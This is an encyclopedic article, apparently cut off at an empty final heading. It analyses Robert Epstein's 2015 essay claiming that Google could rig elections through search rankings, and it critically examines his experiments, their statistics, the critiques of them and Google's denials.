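# Robert Epstein's 2015 essay "How Google Could Rig the 2016 Election"

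## What the essay claimed

"How Google Could Rig the 2016 Election" is an essay by the American psychologist Robert Epstein, which Politico Magazine published on 19 August 2015. Epstein argued that Google could decide a close national election through the order in which it lists search results, without voters noticing. According to the Los Angeles Times article *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019), he was senior research psychologist at the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology, a nonprofit in Vista, California, and a former editor in chief of Psychology Today. He relied on experiments he had conducted with Ronald Robertson, a researcher at the same institute. The following account is based on press coverage of the essay, the scientific paper behind it and Epstein's later testimony, rather than on the essay itself.

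The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the findings online on 4 August 2015, about two weeks before the essay appeared, in a paper whose title begins *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*. Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper as an appendix to *America's Digital Shield*, his written testimony to the US Senate. Wired covered the findings within days, and PJ Media's *Google Search Results Could Steal the Presidency* (2015) summarised Wired's report on 8 August. Epstein and Robertson's abstract refers to "a search engine company" in general, whereas the essay's title names Google and the 2016 election.

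### Why the top of the list matters

A search engine scores the pages in its index using the words a user types and many other signals, then lists them by score. This order is called the search ranking. Search companies keep their formulas secret and change them often. Google changed its own more than once a day on average, according to CNN Money. Users and website owners also influence the ranking. The sociologist Tripodi told the US Senate that the terms users type are an essential part of how search algorithms function, and website owners adjust their pages to rank higher, which is known as search engine optimisation.

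Search users mostly click results near the top. Epstein and Robertson cite an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine, in which 32.5 percent went to the first result, 17.6 percent to the second and 91.5 percent to the first page. The last result on the first page drew 140 percent more clicks than the next result, at the top of the second page. In eye-tracking studies, people focused on the highest results even when lower ones were more relevant.

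Search rankings influence voters partly because people favor what comes first in a list. Candidates gain votes when their names come first on a ballot, by 15 percent in one experiment that Epstein and Robertson cite. Epstein thinks search results influence people more than other lists do because daily use trains people to trust them. Most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Uganda, and the correct answer is almost always at the top. People then also trust the top results when they search for the best candidate, a question with no simple factual answer. In a later experiment, Epstein put the answers to simple questions at random positions in the list, and politically biased results then had less influence on the participants.

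### From a ranking to a result

The essay based its argument on experiments in which search rankings that favoured one candidate shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20 percent or more. Most participants showed no awareness of the bias. In the US experiments, the undecided voters were people who did not know the candidates. Epstein and Robertson named the shift in preferences the search engine manipulation effect, or SEME. Consumer Watchdog's *Will Google Choose The Next President?* quotes the essay's point that half of all US presidential elections had margins under 7.6 percent, and that the 2012 margin of 3.9 percent was "well within Google's control". Epstein therefore concluded that Google could already swing the result in more than a quarter of national elections around the world.

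That last figure is an estimate of how many elections are close. Epstein told Wired that he and Robertson had based it on win margins around the world, a remark reproduced in The Stream's *Google's Search Algorithms Could Steal the Presidency*. A win margin is the gap between the winner and the runner-up as a share of the votes. An election falls within the quarter because its margin was small, whether or not anyone looked at the search results its voters saw.

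According to Epstein and Robertson, how close an election must be for search rankings to decide it depends on what share of voters are undecided and online, and what proportion of those voters the rankings can shift. In the researchers' measure, a 20 percent shift means 20 percent more people choose the favoured candidate. If 100 undecided voters would otherwise split 50 to 50, they would then split 60 to 40, a gap of 20 percentage points within this group. In general, if the group makes up a fraction *u* of the electorate and the shift is *m*, rankings can create or close a margin of *u* × *m*. For the 3.9 percent margin of 2012, with *m* at 20 percent, *u* has to be 19.5 percent of everyone who voted. With the 37 percent shift from the researchers' national US sample, *u* drops to about 10.5 percent.

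Those are large groups, given that every member has to be undecided, look the candidates up on Google, and see results that lean the same way. Whether 2012 was "well within" reach depends on how many such voters there were, which can't be determined from the win margin alone. National margins are also a poor measure for the United States, where electors chosen state by state pick the president. This can make manipulation easier. Epstein and Robertson note that 537 votes decided Florida, and with it the presidency, in 2000, and that the researchers DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that biased Fox News coverage had shifted 10,757 votes there.

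Epstein singled out search engines rather than television networks because networks have competitors. A voter can change channels, and a candidate who suffers on one network can seek coverage on another, but Google had two-thirds of the US search market and 90 percent of Europe's at the time. In an earlier release on the Indian part of the research, quoted by India TV, he did not object to two candidates both trying to push their rankings up, since they would be competing. He worried about a monopolist favouring one of them, because no one could counter it. In the essay, he added that the influence was "virtually invisible" and that no regulation anywhere specifically forbade it, in a passage quoted in *Researchers claim that Google could 'rig the 2016 election'* (Addady, 2015).

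### Three routes to a rigged election

Epstein described three ways this might happen. In one, Google's executives decide which candidate is best for the country and adjust the rankings in that candidate's favor. Consumer Watchdog reports that he thought this the least plausible of the three. In another, a rogue employee with access to the code adjusts the rankings alone, without the company's leaders knowing. John Simpson, who wrote the Consumer Watchdog piece, did not find that far-fetched, because a single employee had been blamed when Google's Street View cars collected private Wi-Fi data.

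In the remaining scenario, which Epstein called the algorithm scenario, everyone at Google is innocent, and the program boosts one candidate because of what the company calls "organic" activity by users. Communications of the ACM's *Search Engine Agendas* describes the process as a "digital bandwagon effect". Roughly, when people search for a candidate, the program would treat their activity as a sign of relevance and rank pages that favour the candidate higher. Undecided voters would read those pages first, and some would become supporters who search for the candidate too.

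Google replied at the time that it had never re-ranked results to manipulate its users. This addresses the scenario involving executives and perhaps the one involving a rogue employee. Even if the reply was true, the algorithm could still be favouring a candidate without anyone intending it.

But the algorithm scenario assumes that search results would come to favour one candidate without anyone intending it, and would favour the same candidate for a great many undecided voters. In the other two scenarios, an executive or a rogue employee would bias the results on purpose. The experiments could not show that an algorithm does this by itself, because Epstein and Robertson had arranged the order of the results themselves. Heavy search activity also does not necessarily produce favourable results, since a scandal makes people search for a candidate too, and the pages that rise may be damaging.

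Epstein said only that Google could be manipulating elections deliberately, not that it was. CNN Money quoted his line that Google "could easily be flipping elections worldwide as you read this" and noted that he stopped short of saying it would. He acknowledged to Communications of the ACM that there was no evidence any search company had ever tried. He made a much stronger claim about the search algorithm, writing that his research suggested it "has been determining the outcomes of close elections worldwide for years". In their scientific paper, he and Robertson had qualified this with "perhaps". Laboratory experiments with a mock search engine cannot establish the stronger claim about past elections without some record of how real rankings leaned.

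### Western Union in 1876

Epstein cited as a precedent the 1876 presidential election, in which the Republican Rutherford B. Hayes narrowly beat the Democrat Samuel Tilden. Western Union had a monopoly on the telegraph and an exclusive contract to carry the Associated Press's news. Epstein said the company used these to ensure that only positive stories about Hayes went out. It also shared the telegrams of Tilden's campaign staff with Hayes's staff, according to *Google's Potential Influence*, a summary of the essay on a University of North Carolina law journals site.

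There is decent support for the claim that Western Union was partisan. In *The Love of Monopoly*, a review of Richard John's history of American telecommunications, the legal scholar Tim Wu credits John and other writers with evidence that the company meddled in politics and systematically invaded political privacy, though he does not single out the 1876 election. Wu's own book *The Master Switch* describes a specific incident, which History News Network's *Communications Companies Have Been Spying on You Since the 19th Century* retells. Early returns favoured Tilden. To keep Hayes from conceding, Western Union leaked a telegram to the New York Times showing that the Democrats were not yet sure they had won. The paper told the Republicans, who fought on.

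The historian Thomas Jepsen gives a rather different picture of Western Union's part in the dispute that followed. In *Reversing the whispering gallery of Dionysius*, Jepsen (2014) writes that Tilden had a clear majority of the popular vote, but four states produced rival sets of electors. When a House committee demanded telegrams about the count in Louisiana, Western Union's president, William Orton, refused to let his staff become "spies and detectives" against their customers. The company gave way in January 1877, under threat of imprisonment, and agreed to release about three thousand messages. By then, House and Senate committees had agreed to let an independent commission decide the dispute. The commission, made up of eight Republicans and seven Democrats, awarded Hayes every contested vote. Jepsen concludes that the controversy over the subpoenaed telegrams had little effect on the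 outcome. He does not discuss the alleged leaks to Hayes's side.

The precedent is therefore a fair warning that an information monopoly may take sides, but a much weaker example of a monopoly deciding an election. Whatever Western Union did to the news, most voters chose Tilden. He lost by one electoral vote, and when the margin is that small, almost anything can count as the cause. The Hayes Presidential Library's *Another Look at the Election of 1876* notes that Tilden would have won if Colorado, with its three electors, had not become a state that summer.

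### Modi in 2014

Epstein's more recent example was India, where Narendra Modi won the 2014 national election. He wrote that it was "possible that Google decided the winner", in a passage quoted in a post on the forum MetaFilter, *Can Google Rig Elections?* (2015). He cited Google's own daily data on election-related searches, which showed Modi ahead of his rivals in search activity by more than 25 percent for 61 consecutive days before the final votes. Epstein argued that higher search rankings for Modi could easily have generated that volume.

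Higher rankings for one candidate could have produced the search volumes, but there is a simpler explanation. People look up the front-runner, and a candidate who dominates the news will dominate searches too. The data record what people typed, so they can't test Epstein's hypothesis, which is about the order of the results people then saw. Testing it would require the results pages Indian voters got at the time and a judgement of which candidate each page favoured.

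In The Quint's *Winning 2014*, an Indian commentary on the scientific paper, Anirudh Bhattacharya called any Google effect on Modi's victory "unclear". He pointed out that the Indian experiment had used 2,150 undecided voters who spoke English, and that few people in India were then online. Low internet use matters most for the essay's suggestion, because rankings can reach only voters who search.

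### The remedies

Epstein wanted government to regulate and monitor election-related rankings, as he had already said in the release on the Indian study. His main proposal was based on the equal-time rule of American broadcasting, which requires a station that airs one candidate to offer an equivalent opportunity to opponents who ask for it. Search engines would mix their results so that no candidate had an advantage in rank. He also suggested a warning above political results, like the labels on advertisements, telling users that the order might favour the candidates near the top. He doubted that search companies would adopt either measure voluntarily, and told Communications of the ACM that browsers could apply both automatically whenever a candidate's name appeared in the results.

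Epstein said in the essay that mixing results or showing alerts suppressed the effect somewhat. But he also found that the few participants who noticed the bias tended to shift even further towards the favoured candidate, apparently because they assumed there was a good reason for it. A warning that only makes people aware of bias might therefore not protect them. Karrie Karahalios, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought warnings insufficient for other reasons and argued for outside checks on the algorithms, including programs that pose as users and record what they receive. No such records supported the algorithm scenario in 2015.

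Mixing the results is the more drastic measure. Someone has to judge which candidate each page favours. For the first experiments, three independent observers rated 30 pages about a past election, but a live campaign produces new pages every hour. Google would also have to deliberately re-rank election results, which it said it had never done to influence its users. Epstein could reply that leaving the algorithm alone doesn't protect an election if the algorithm can determine who wins without any intervention.

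Any such rule would also meet legal resistance, since search companies and many defenders of the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, strongly oppose government regulation of search. The law professor Frank Pasquale, who had proposed a Federal Search Commission in 2008, countered that search engines are more like common carriers, which government already regulates, than like the press.

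## The experiments behind the essay

The essay's figures come from five experiments with 4,556 participants, which Epstein and Robertson reported in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015). They ran the first three in San Diego, with 102 people each, and repeated the third online with 2,100 Americans. They recruited 2,150 voters in India for the last experiment, during the 2014 national election.

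### The same pages in a different order

Participants read short biographies of the candidates, rated each candidate, and said whom they would vote for that day. They then had up to 15 minutes on Kadoodle, a mock search engine that listed 30 real search results over five pages, before answering the same questions again. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, but the order depended on the group, which the researchers assigned at random. One bias group saw the pages most favourable to one candidate first, then the neutral ones, then those most favourable to the opponent. Another bias group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither candidate.

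Since the groups saw the same web pages, any difference between them had to come from the order or from chance. This is a good design for showing that order matters, but it is harder to tell how much it matters in an ordinary search, because the lists were extreme. In the first experiment, all six results on the first page favoured the same candidate, and participants spent most of their time on that page.

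The Americans chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election. Epstein and Robertson picked a foreign election so that nobody would arrive with a preference. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants' average familiarity with the candidates was 1.4 in San Diego and 1.9 online. The Indian participants, whom the researchers recruited as undecided voters who had not yet voted, knew their candidates much better. Their average familiarity with Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal and Narendra Modi was between 7.7 and 8.5. The Indian experiment had three bias groups, one for each candidate, and no control group.

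### What happened to the votes

Epstein and Robertson call their measure of the shift vote manipulation power (VMP). It is the percentage increase in votes for the favoured candidate across all the bias groups combined.

| Experiment | People in bias groups | Votes for the favoured candidate, before and after | VMP | Gain in percentage points | Showed no awareness of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
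| San Diego 1 | 68 | 31 → 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 | 75% |
| San Diego 2 | 68 | 30 → 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 | 85% |
| San Diego 3 | 68 | 30 → 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 | 100% |
| US online | 1,400 | 701 → 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 | 91.4% |
| India | 2,150 | 728 → 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 | 99.5% |

The San Diego figures are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first experiment runs from 30.8 to 66.0 percent, and Epstein and Robertson acknowledged that small samples from one city might have exaggerated the effect. The online experiment addresses that concern fairly well, with a narrower interval of 33.5 to 40.7 percent. Half of its participants called themselves liberal and four-fifths were under 45. When the researchers reweighted the sample for age, sex, race and education, VMP was still 36.7 or 33.5 percent, depending on the method.

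So the effect on people who know nothing about the candidates looks reliable. The drop to 10.6 percent in India matters more for the essay, because the India experiment was the only one with real voters in a live campaign. Familiarity probably explains part of the drop. Even in the online experiment, VMP was 38.7 percent among people who knew little about the Australian candidates and 19.3 percent among those who said they knew them well.

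The researchers' unfamiliarity with Indian politics may also have weakened the rankings. On 30 April 2014, partway through the election, they adjusted the lists on the advice of a local consultant. VMP was 9.5 percent before the change and 12.3 percent after it, though the confidence intervals overlap. The English-speaking sample did not resemble the Indian electorate, since nine in ten participants had a university degree.

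### Hiding the bias

The essay called the influence virtually invisible, a claim that depends on a small change to the lists. In the second San Diego experiment, the researchers swapped the fourth result with the 27th, so that a page favouring the opponent appeared among the top six. In the third experiment and the national online sample, they swapped the third result with the 28th, which hid the bias better because people pay more attention to higher positions. As the table shows, the share of San Diego participants who showed no awareness of the bias rose from 75 percent to 100 percent.

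"Showed no awareness" has a narrow meaning here. After searching, participants could tick a box if something about the rankings had bothered them, and then explain what. The researchers counted people as aware only if they ticked the box and typed a word or phrase suggesting bias, such as "skewed" or "pro Gillard". They did not ask about bias directly, because a leading question can prompt people to report things they never noticed.

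This method misses anyone who saw the slant but didn't mind it, or who described it in other words. Epstein and Robertson admitted that they had probably undercounted. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, call the same measure a lower bound. Many more people notice the bias when it isn't disguised. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used undisguised lists on three topics other than elections, and between 28.6 and 50.3 percent of people in the bias groups noticed the bias.

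The essay's claim that people who notice the bias are swayed even more had modest support in 2015. Online, VMP was 45.0 percent for the 120 participants who showed awareness and 36.3 percent for the rest, but the confidence interval for the aware group ran from 32.4 to 57.6 percent. A later experiment by Epstein and colleagues gives better evidence. VMP was 67.9 percent for aware participants and 36.8 percent for the others, a statistically significant difference.

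### What a VMP of 37.1 percent means

In the online experiment, 37.1 percent is the increase in the number of people choosing the candidate their search rankings favoured, not the share of voters who changed their minds. Each of the two bias groups had 700 people. Before searching, 317 of those about to see pro-Gillard rankings chose Gillard, and 384 of those about to see pro-Abbott rankings chose Abbott, a total of 701. Afterwards the numbers were 489 and 472, a total of 961. The net gain of 260, after subtracting people who switched the other way, is 37.1 percent of 701 but only 18.6 percent of the 1,400 people in the two groups.

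The gap is wider in India, where the favoured candidate started with about a third of the votes instead of half. The 77 additional votes are 10.6 percent of the original 728 votes but 3.6 percent of the 2,150 participants.

Epstein and Robertson write in their abstract that biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences "by 20% or more", but the figure for India was 10.6 percent. They also gave a higher figure for India that excludes 56 people who chose the favoured candidate before searching and someone else afterwards. They reasoned that a search company could identify people who react against a biased list and would not show it to them. Without those 56 people, the favoured candidates had 672 votes before the search and 805 after it, a VMP of 19.8 percent. For the rankings adjusted on the consultant's advice, the same kind of exclusion raises the VMP from 12.3 to 24.5 percent.

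But the researchers identified these 56 people by how they voted at the end, and a company would have to identify them beforehand. Some people also change their answers whatever ranking they see. Epstein and colleagues showed neutral rankings for the 2015 British election to a group of 400. In that group, 52 people switched to Ed Miliband and 39 switched to David Cameron, a net movement of 13. Excluding the 39 makes it look as if the neutral rankings moved 14 percent of the remaining people to Miliband, while excluding the 52 instead makes it look as if they moved 11 percent to Cameron. Dropping everyone who moved in one direction makes ordinary changes of mind look like an effect of the rankings, so 10.6 percent is the better estimate for India.

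The 80 percent figure that Epstein has repeated for years comes from the online experiment. It is the VMP of participants who described themselves as moderate Republicans, the highest of the many subgroups he and Robertson examined. Judging by its confidence interval, 62.5 to 97.5 percent, about 20 of them chose the favoured candidate before searching and about 36 did afterwards, a difference of about 16 people. The lowest VMP in the same experiment was 15 percent, among people with an uncommon party affiliation. In India, the subgroups ranged from 72.7 percent for unemployed men in Kerala to minus 11.8 percent for conservative women. With so many small and overlapping groups, some extreme values will occur by chance.

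### How close the election has to be

Epstein and Robertson's paper writes the margin calculation described earlier as

*W* = *i* × *u* × VMP

where *W* is the largest win margin that rankings could overturn, *i* is the share of voters who are online, and *u* is now the share of those online voters who are undecided.

The formula assumes two evenly matched candidates. A VMP of 37.1 percent then means that about 18.6 points of the undecided vote shift from the opponent to the favoured candidate, which changes the margin by 37.1 points.

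The essay's example was the 2012 presidential election, which had a margin of 3.9 percent. According to figures that Epstein and Robertson cite, 84 percent of registered US voters used the internet that year. If 10 percent of those were undecided, as in both of the researchers' worked examples, 8.4 percent of the electorate was open to influence. VMP would have to be about 46 percent to overturn the 3.9 percent margin.

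Only the first two San Diego experiments reached that level. The online sample's 37.1 percent would overturn a margin of 3.1 percent, and India's 10.6 percent would overturn one of about 0.9 percent. Epstein and Robertson's own examples, with slightly different assumptions, give 2 percent and 1.2 percent. Effects of this size could decide a very close election, such as the Australian one used in the experiments, which had a margin of 0.24 percent, but they do not put the 2012 election "well within" anyone's control.

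These margins would grow in direct proportion to the number of undecided voters. With the VMP measured in India, though, rankings could overturn the 2012 result only if about 44 percent of internet users were undecided.

Even 0.9 percent is too high, because the Indian figure comes from a three-candidate contest. According to the paper's supporting information, the margin that rankings can control in such a race is 75 to 100 percent of the two-candidate value. The lower limit appears to be wrong. Epstein and Robertson describe an even three-way split, in which the favoured candidate starts with a third of the undecided voters, but they use the two-candidate starting share of one half. With a third, the lower limit is 50 percent. Working directly from India's gain of 3.6 points avoids the problem. If all the new votes come from the closest rival, the margin among undecided voters changes by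 7.2 points, and if they come equally from both rivals, it changes by 5.4. Under the American assumptions above, rankings could overturn a margin of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 percent.

Repeated exposure might increase these numbers. The participants searched only once, for about five minutes on average in the online and Indian experiments, whereas a real campaign lasts for months. Epstein and Robertson speculated that hundreds of exposures would make the shift stronger and stable, and Epstein's group later studied the question in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*. Epstein and Robertson also conceded that they could not rule out a temporary effect, since changes of opinion produced in a laboratory sometimes last only hours. If the effect fades before polling day, it would have to be renewed just to stay the same size.

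Epstein and Robertson changed their position on whether a real manipulator would do better or worse than their experiments. In 2015 they wrote that a company able to target vulnerable voters would almost certainly achieve a higher VMP than their own "modest efforts". Two years later, writing with David Lazer and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University, they advised readers to treat their new figure of 39.0 percent as an upper bound, because they had deliberately used the most biased pages they could find and tested them on people unlikely to have strong opinions about the candidates. The later position seems right for an untargeted ranking. Targeting might do better, but none of the five original experiments tested it.

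Epstein and Robertson supported the essay's algorithm scenario only with a computer model, in which rankings and voters' preferences push each other up over a simulated year. They called it "highly conjectural".

### Zweig's critique

In April 2017, Katharina Zweig, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern and a co-founder of the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, published *Watching the watchers*, a detailed critique of the paper. She accepts that the order of results influences votes but considers the published numbers strongly exaggerated. Her main objection is that VMP adds up the effects of opposite manipulations, although a real manipulator would help only one candidate. In the first San Diego experiment, pro-Gillard rankings raised Gillard's votes from 8 to 22, while pro-Abbott rankings raised Abbott's from 23 to 24. VMP combines these results into a single figure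 of 48.4 percent.

Strictly speaking, this is an average, because the calculation also adds up the earlier supporters it divides by. Zweig shows that VMP can exceed 100 percent, using an imaginary contest in which three groups of 600 voters each start with 200 votes for the favoured candidate and end with 420. The VMP is 110 percent, the same as the increase within each group. It exceeds 100 percent because the calculation divides by the candidate's earlier supporters instead of by all the voters, not because it adds the groups together.

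Zweig's objection to the wording still holds. When Epstein and Robertson introduce their margin formula, they describe VMP as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed, but it is about twice the net proportion with two candidates and about three times with three. Zweig concludes that the formula fails too, but it works for two evenly matched candidates. VMP's doubling of the net proportion is correct for calculating a margin, because each voter who switches changes the margin by two votes.

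She also complains that the researchers did not use their control groups as a baseline. In the online experiment, the control group moved towards Gillard by 6.3 points, which suggests that the pages themselves made her look better. Correcting for this lowers the effect of the pro-Gillard rankings from 24.6 points to 18.3 and raises the effect of the pro-Abbott rankings from 12.6 to 18.9. The average stays at 18.6, but the online result looks more consistent across the two candidates.

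For India, where there was no control group, Zweig measures the gain as a share of all participants and finds 2 to 4 percent, depending on the candidate. This describes the data fairly, but its implications for an election depend on whom the participants represent. Zweig doubts that they were really undecided, and 58 percent of them did choose Modi before searching. But if they were closer to ordinary voters, a shift of this size could apply to everyone who searches for the candidates, a far larger group than the undecided. In a talk later that month, Zweig (2017, *Ein Faktencheck*) said that 2 to 4 percent could still decide an American election, though probably not a German one.

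Zweig is right to distrust the 80 percent figure as well. She compares searching through subgroups to throwing a fair die until a long run of sixes comes up. But she attributes the figure to the Indian experiment, when it comes from the American online sample.

Epstein and Robertson do not appear to have answered her directly. In their 2017 paper with Lazer and Wilson, published seven months after her critique, they do not discuss it, but they do report the kind of figure she wanted, shifts as a share of the whole group. Among 800 people who saw biased rankings without any warning, 182 switched to the favoured candidate and 29 switched away. This net gain of 19.1 percentage points corresponds to a VMP of 39.0 percent. Epstein and Li also define the measure correctly, as a percentage increase. The looser reading survives in another of the group's papers, *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*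 from 2025, which still describes the original experiments as shifting the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters".

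## Google's denial and the press debate

Google's first response to the essay repeated, almost word for word, a two-sentence statement it had made in May 2014, when Epstein released the results of his Indian experiment. In the 2014 statement, the company said that it had always aimed to provide "relevant answers" and that changing course "would undermine people's trust in our results and company". Gadgets 360, an Indian technology site, printed that statement in 2014, and Fortune printed the later version in Addady's August 2015 article on the essay.

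Epstein had already called the statement "meaningless" in the essay. In a passage that CNN Money quotes, he asked how giving relevant answers could rule out favouring one candidate, and said that the statement fell "far short of a blanket denial". He had a point, because an admiring profile of a candidate and a report of their latest scandal are both relevant to a search for the candidate's name, and a search engine can rank either one first.

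### Singhal's reply

Amit Singhal, then Google's head of search, denied Epstein's claims in Politico on 26 August 2015. In a passage that Communications of the ACM quotes, he denied that Google had ever changed the order of its results, for elections or anything else, in order "to manipulate user sentiment". He added that the company made no ranking changes "specific to elections or political candidates". According to Machecourt's *What if Google Chose Your Next President For You?* (2015), written for the French site Rue89, Singhal called Epstein's argument a "flawed elections conspiracy theory" and saw "absolutely no truth" in the hypothesis that Google could secretly influence elections. He also cited The Guardian, which had criticised Epstein for claiming more about the Indian election than his study supported.

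Singhal's denial that Google could influence an election was weak, because Google chooses the order of its results and the experiments had shown that the order can change votes, even if by less than the essay suggested. Robertson made this objection in a 2018 article for The Conversation. He also doubted Singhal's claim about re-ranking, because the European Union had fined Google $2.7 billion for ranking its own services above those of competitors. But Singhal had denied only re-ranking meant to manipulate users' sentiment, and Google may have put its own services first simply to gain business.

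Google kept this qualification in a later statement, quoted in The Daily Signal's *4 Things to Know About Trump's New Voter Fraud Claim*, that it had never "re-ranked or altered search results to manipulate political sentiment". Google re-ranks results all the time in the ordinary sense, since changes to its algorithm reorder pages. Singhal denied doing so for a particular purpose, which outsiders can't determine from the results alone.

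Singhal's denial is strongest against the essay's scenario of executives choosing a president. As head of search, he would probably know about such a decision, and a leaked memo could prove him wrong. He could not vouch in the same way for a rogue employee, who would have hidden the change from him too. Google came closest to addressing that possibility in a 2014 statement, which appears on a website of the United Nations Alliance of Civilizations (UNAOC). It said that it "rigorously" protected the integrity of its algorithms, but did not say how. Singhal's assurance makes the algorithm scenario slightly more worrying, because if Google made no adjustments for elections, it also made none to correct a slant that arose by itself.

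Google's best argument is that its advertising business depends on people trusting its results, and proof that it had slanted an election would put that trust at risk. It also had safer ways to gain political influence. Machecourt mentions its legal political donations, the staff who had moved to the Obama administration, and Stephanie Hannon, who had left Google to become Hillary Clinton's technology chief. Epstein saw a motive in these ties, but they also gave Google less need to manipulate the rankings. A plot would be hard to keep secret at a company whose employees protest openly. Robertson reports that more than 3,100 of them signed a letter in 2018 against the use of their work in warfare technology. Epstein conceded in 2015 that nobody had any evidence of manipulation.

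Fear of losing users' trust is a weak deterrent if most users can't tell a slanted list from a neutral one. Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher who advised Google on Europe's "right to be forgotten" rules, pointed out to Communications of the ACM that Volkswagen had recently been caught manipulating its engine software to fool regulators and customers. "Nothing wrong has happened so far, but that's not a strategy," he said of Google. He thought the risk was greater because people don't pay for searches and so have no customers' rights. But he found his contacts at the company "open-minded and sensible" about regulation.

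Pasquale and Karahalios, both quoted in the same article, wanted outsiders to be able to check the algorithms. Pasquale supported a committee of technical, legal and business experts to advise the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, on whether the big platforms' algorithms were fair. Karahalios and her colleagues had proposed five kinds of outside audit in 2014, including one that would recruit crowds of people online to do the testing. She also wanted search pages to show why a result ranks high, for example by using larger type for pages with many links, and she wanted users to have some control over the algorithm. More than half of the 40 students in one of her studies were "surprised and angered" to learn that an algorithm selects what they see in Facebook's News Feed.

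Supporters of audits admitted that audits raise technical and legal difficulties. But an audit of a large collection of results pages could show whether the rankings leaned towards a candidate, whatever the cause, which Singhal's denial left open. To find the cause, investigators would still need access to the code or to the people who had changed it.

### How the press reported the numbers

Many outlets repeated the essay's figures without explaining them. Fortune and Rue89 both printed the 20 and 80 percent numbers, and Zweig later complained about how widely established newspapers and magazines had quoted the researchers. CNN Money wrongly reported that the study had "boosted a candidate's favorability rating by between 37% and 63%". Those numbers are the range of VMP in the four American experiments, and VMP is based on votes, not favourability ratings. CNN Money also counted the Indian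 participants in its total of 4,500 but left out their much lower VMP of 10.6 percent.

Wired used the 48.4 percent figure from the first San Diego experiment. In an excerpt reproduced in Hot Air's *Google's search algorithm could steal the presidency* (2015), it reported that people were "more likely to vote for" the favoured candidate "by more than 48 percent". This is defensible as a relative increase, but a reader could easily conclude that nearly half the participants had switched, when the actual gain was 15 votes among 68 people. Machecourt's French text is clearer than most because it quotes Epstein as saying that the proportion of people supporting a candidate can rise by 20 percent. The English translation instead describes voting preferences as "shifted by 20 percent or more".

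Edgar Wilson, a sceptic writing for the Independent Voter News site, also got the numbers wrong. He took the essay to mean that Google could hijack elections "by a margin of 20-80% of voters", which confuses a shift among undecided voters with the margin of a whole election. In *Google Is Not Taking over the World*, Wilson argues that Google is "little more than a window to the web". He reasons that Google doesn't write the pages, so its results can only be as biased as the people who create, read and share them. He adds that voters who want both sides can include "pros and cons" in their search.

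In the experiments, changing the order of the same pages was enough to change votes, which largely answers the window argument. Wilson's account of how partisan readers determine what rises to the top also fits the algorithm scenario rather well.

In December 2015, Techdirt, a technology blog, made a similar argument against an analysis of real search results. For Slate, Daniel Trielli, Sean Mussenden and Nicholas Diakopoulos had collected the top ten Google results for each of 16 presidential candidates and had crowdsourced reviewers rate them. Democrats had seven favourable results on average and Republicans 5.9. Nine of the ten results for the Democrat Bernie Sanders were very positive. The Washington Post headlined its coverage "How Google Is Pushing You To Vote For Bernie Sanders", although the article said the numbers didn't mean that Google was backing the Democrats. Techdirt's *No,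 Google Isn't 'Pushing' People To Vote For Bernie Sanders* called the difference between the parties "a statistical nothing" and argued that voters influence Google's results, rather than the other way round.

Both can be true, as a Techdirt reader pointed out in the comments. Still, Slate's figures are poor evidence for the algorithm scenario. They come from separate searches for each candidate's name, where the candidate's own website and social media accounts increase the number of favourable pages. Someone who looked up Sanders and then a typical Republican would have seen mostly favourable pages about each. Participants in Epstein and Robertson's experiments instead saw pages about rival candidates in a single list, with pages favouring one candidate at the top.

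Brookings, a Washington think tank, made a more useful criticism of the Indian study. It pointed out that Epstein and Robertson assumed the same effect on every undecided voter, and that some voters don't use search engines to learn about candidates. The formula in the researchers' 2015 paper accounts for offline voters, but not for those who are online and never look the candidates up.

### The hacked website

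Some readers distrusted the essay because of its author. In the MetaFilter discussion *Can Google Rig Elections?*, a user soon brought up Epstein's 2012 quarrel with Google. The Washington Post had described him as "a vocal critic of Google" in May 2014, in a report quoted in *Can Google Influence Elections?*, a post by KindMind on the technology forum Slashdot.

Epstein tells the story in *Why Google Should Be Regulated (Part 2)*. On New Year's Day 2012, he woke to nine emails from Google, which had found that his professional website was redirecting visitors to a malicious site in India. Google's search results carried the warning "This site may harm your computer", and most browsers blocked direct visits to the site. Epstein and his helpers couldn't find the malicious code, and nobody at Google who could help would take his call. According to the MetaFilter discussion, he emailed Google's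 chief executive and its lawyer, his own congressman and several news organisations, and threatened legal action.

A New York Times blogger wrote about the case on 5 January. The article caught the attention of a systems analyst, who found 20 lines of hostile code in a configuration file. Epstein's side fixed the problem the next day. Google removed most of the blocks about 30 hours later, and the last one after three more days.

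Hackers had broken into the site, and Epstein doesn't dispute this. The mailing-list post *Psychologist goes ballistic when Google "blocks" his infected site* quotes the New York Times as saying that most people who commented on the case there thought Epstein "too quick to shoot the messenger". Epstein accepts that a search engine should warn people about dangerous sites, but he objects that a private company can also block direct visits and that a site's owner has nobody to appeal to. He writes that the experience "opened my eyes to the real threat that an unregulated Google poses".

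His critics are therefore right that the quarrel shaped his views, and it came before the experiments, which Robertson dates from 2013. But a grudge can't explain why people who saw search results in different orders voted differently. Epstein and Robertson assigned participants at random and published the votes from before and after the searches, so even a critic like Zweig could recalculate the effect. Motive matters more in how the researchers chose to present their results. The relative measure, the 80 percent subgroup and the higher of the two Indian figures all made the effect look larger. Readers have good reason to prefer the plainer numbers, which still show an effect.

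### Search suggestions in 2016

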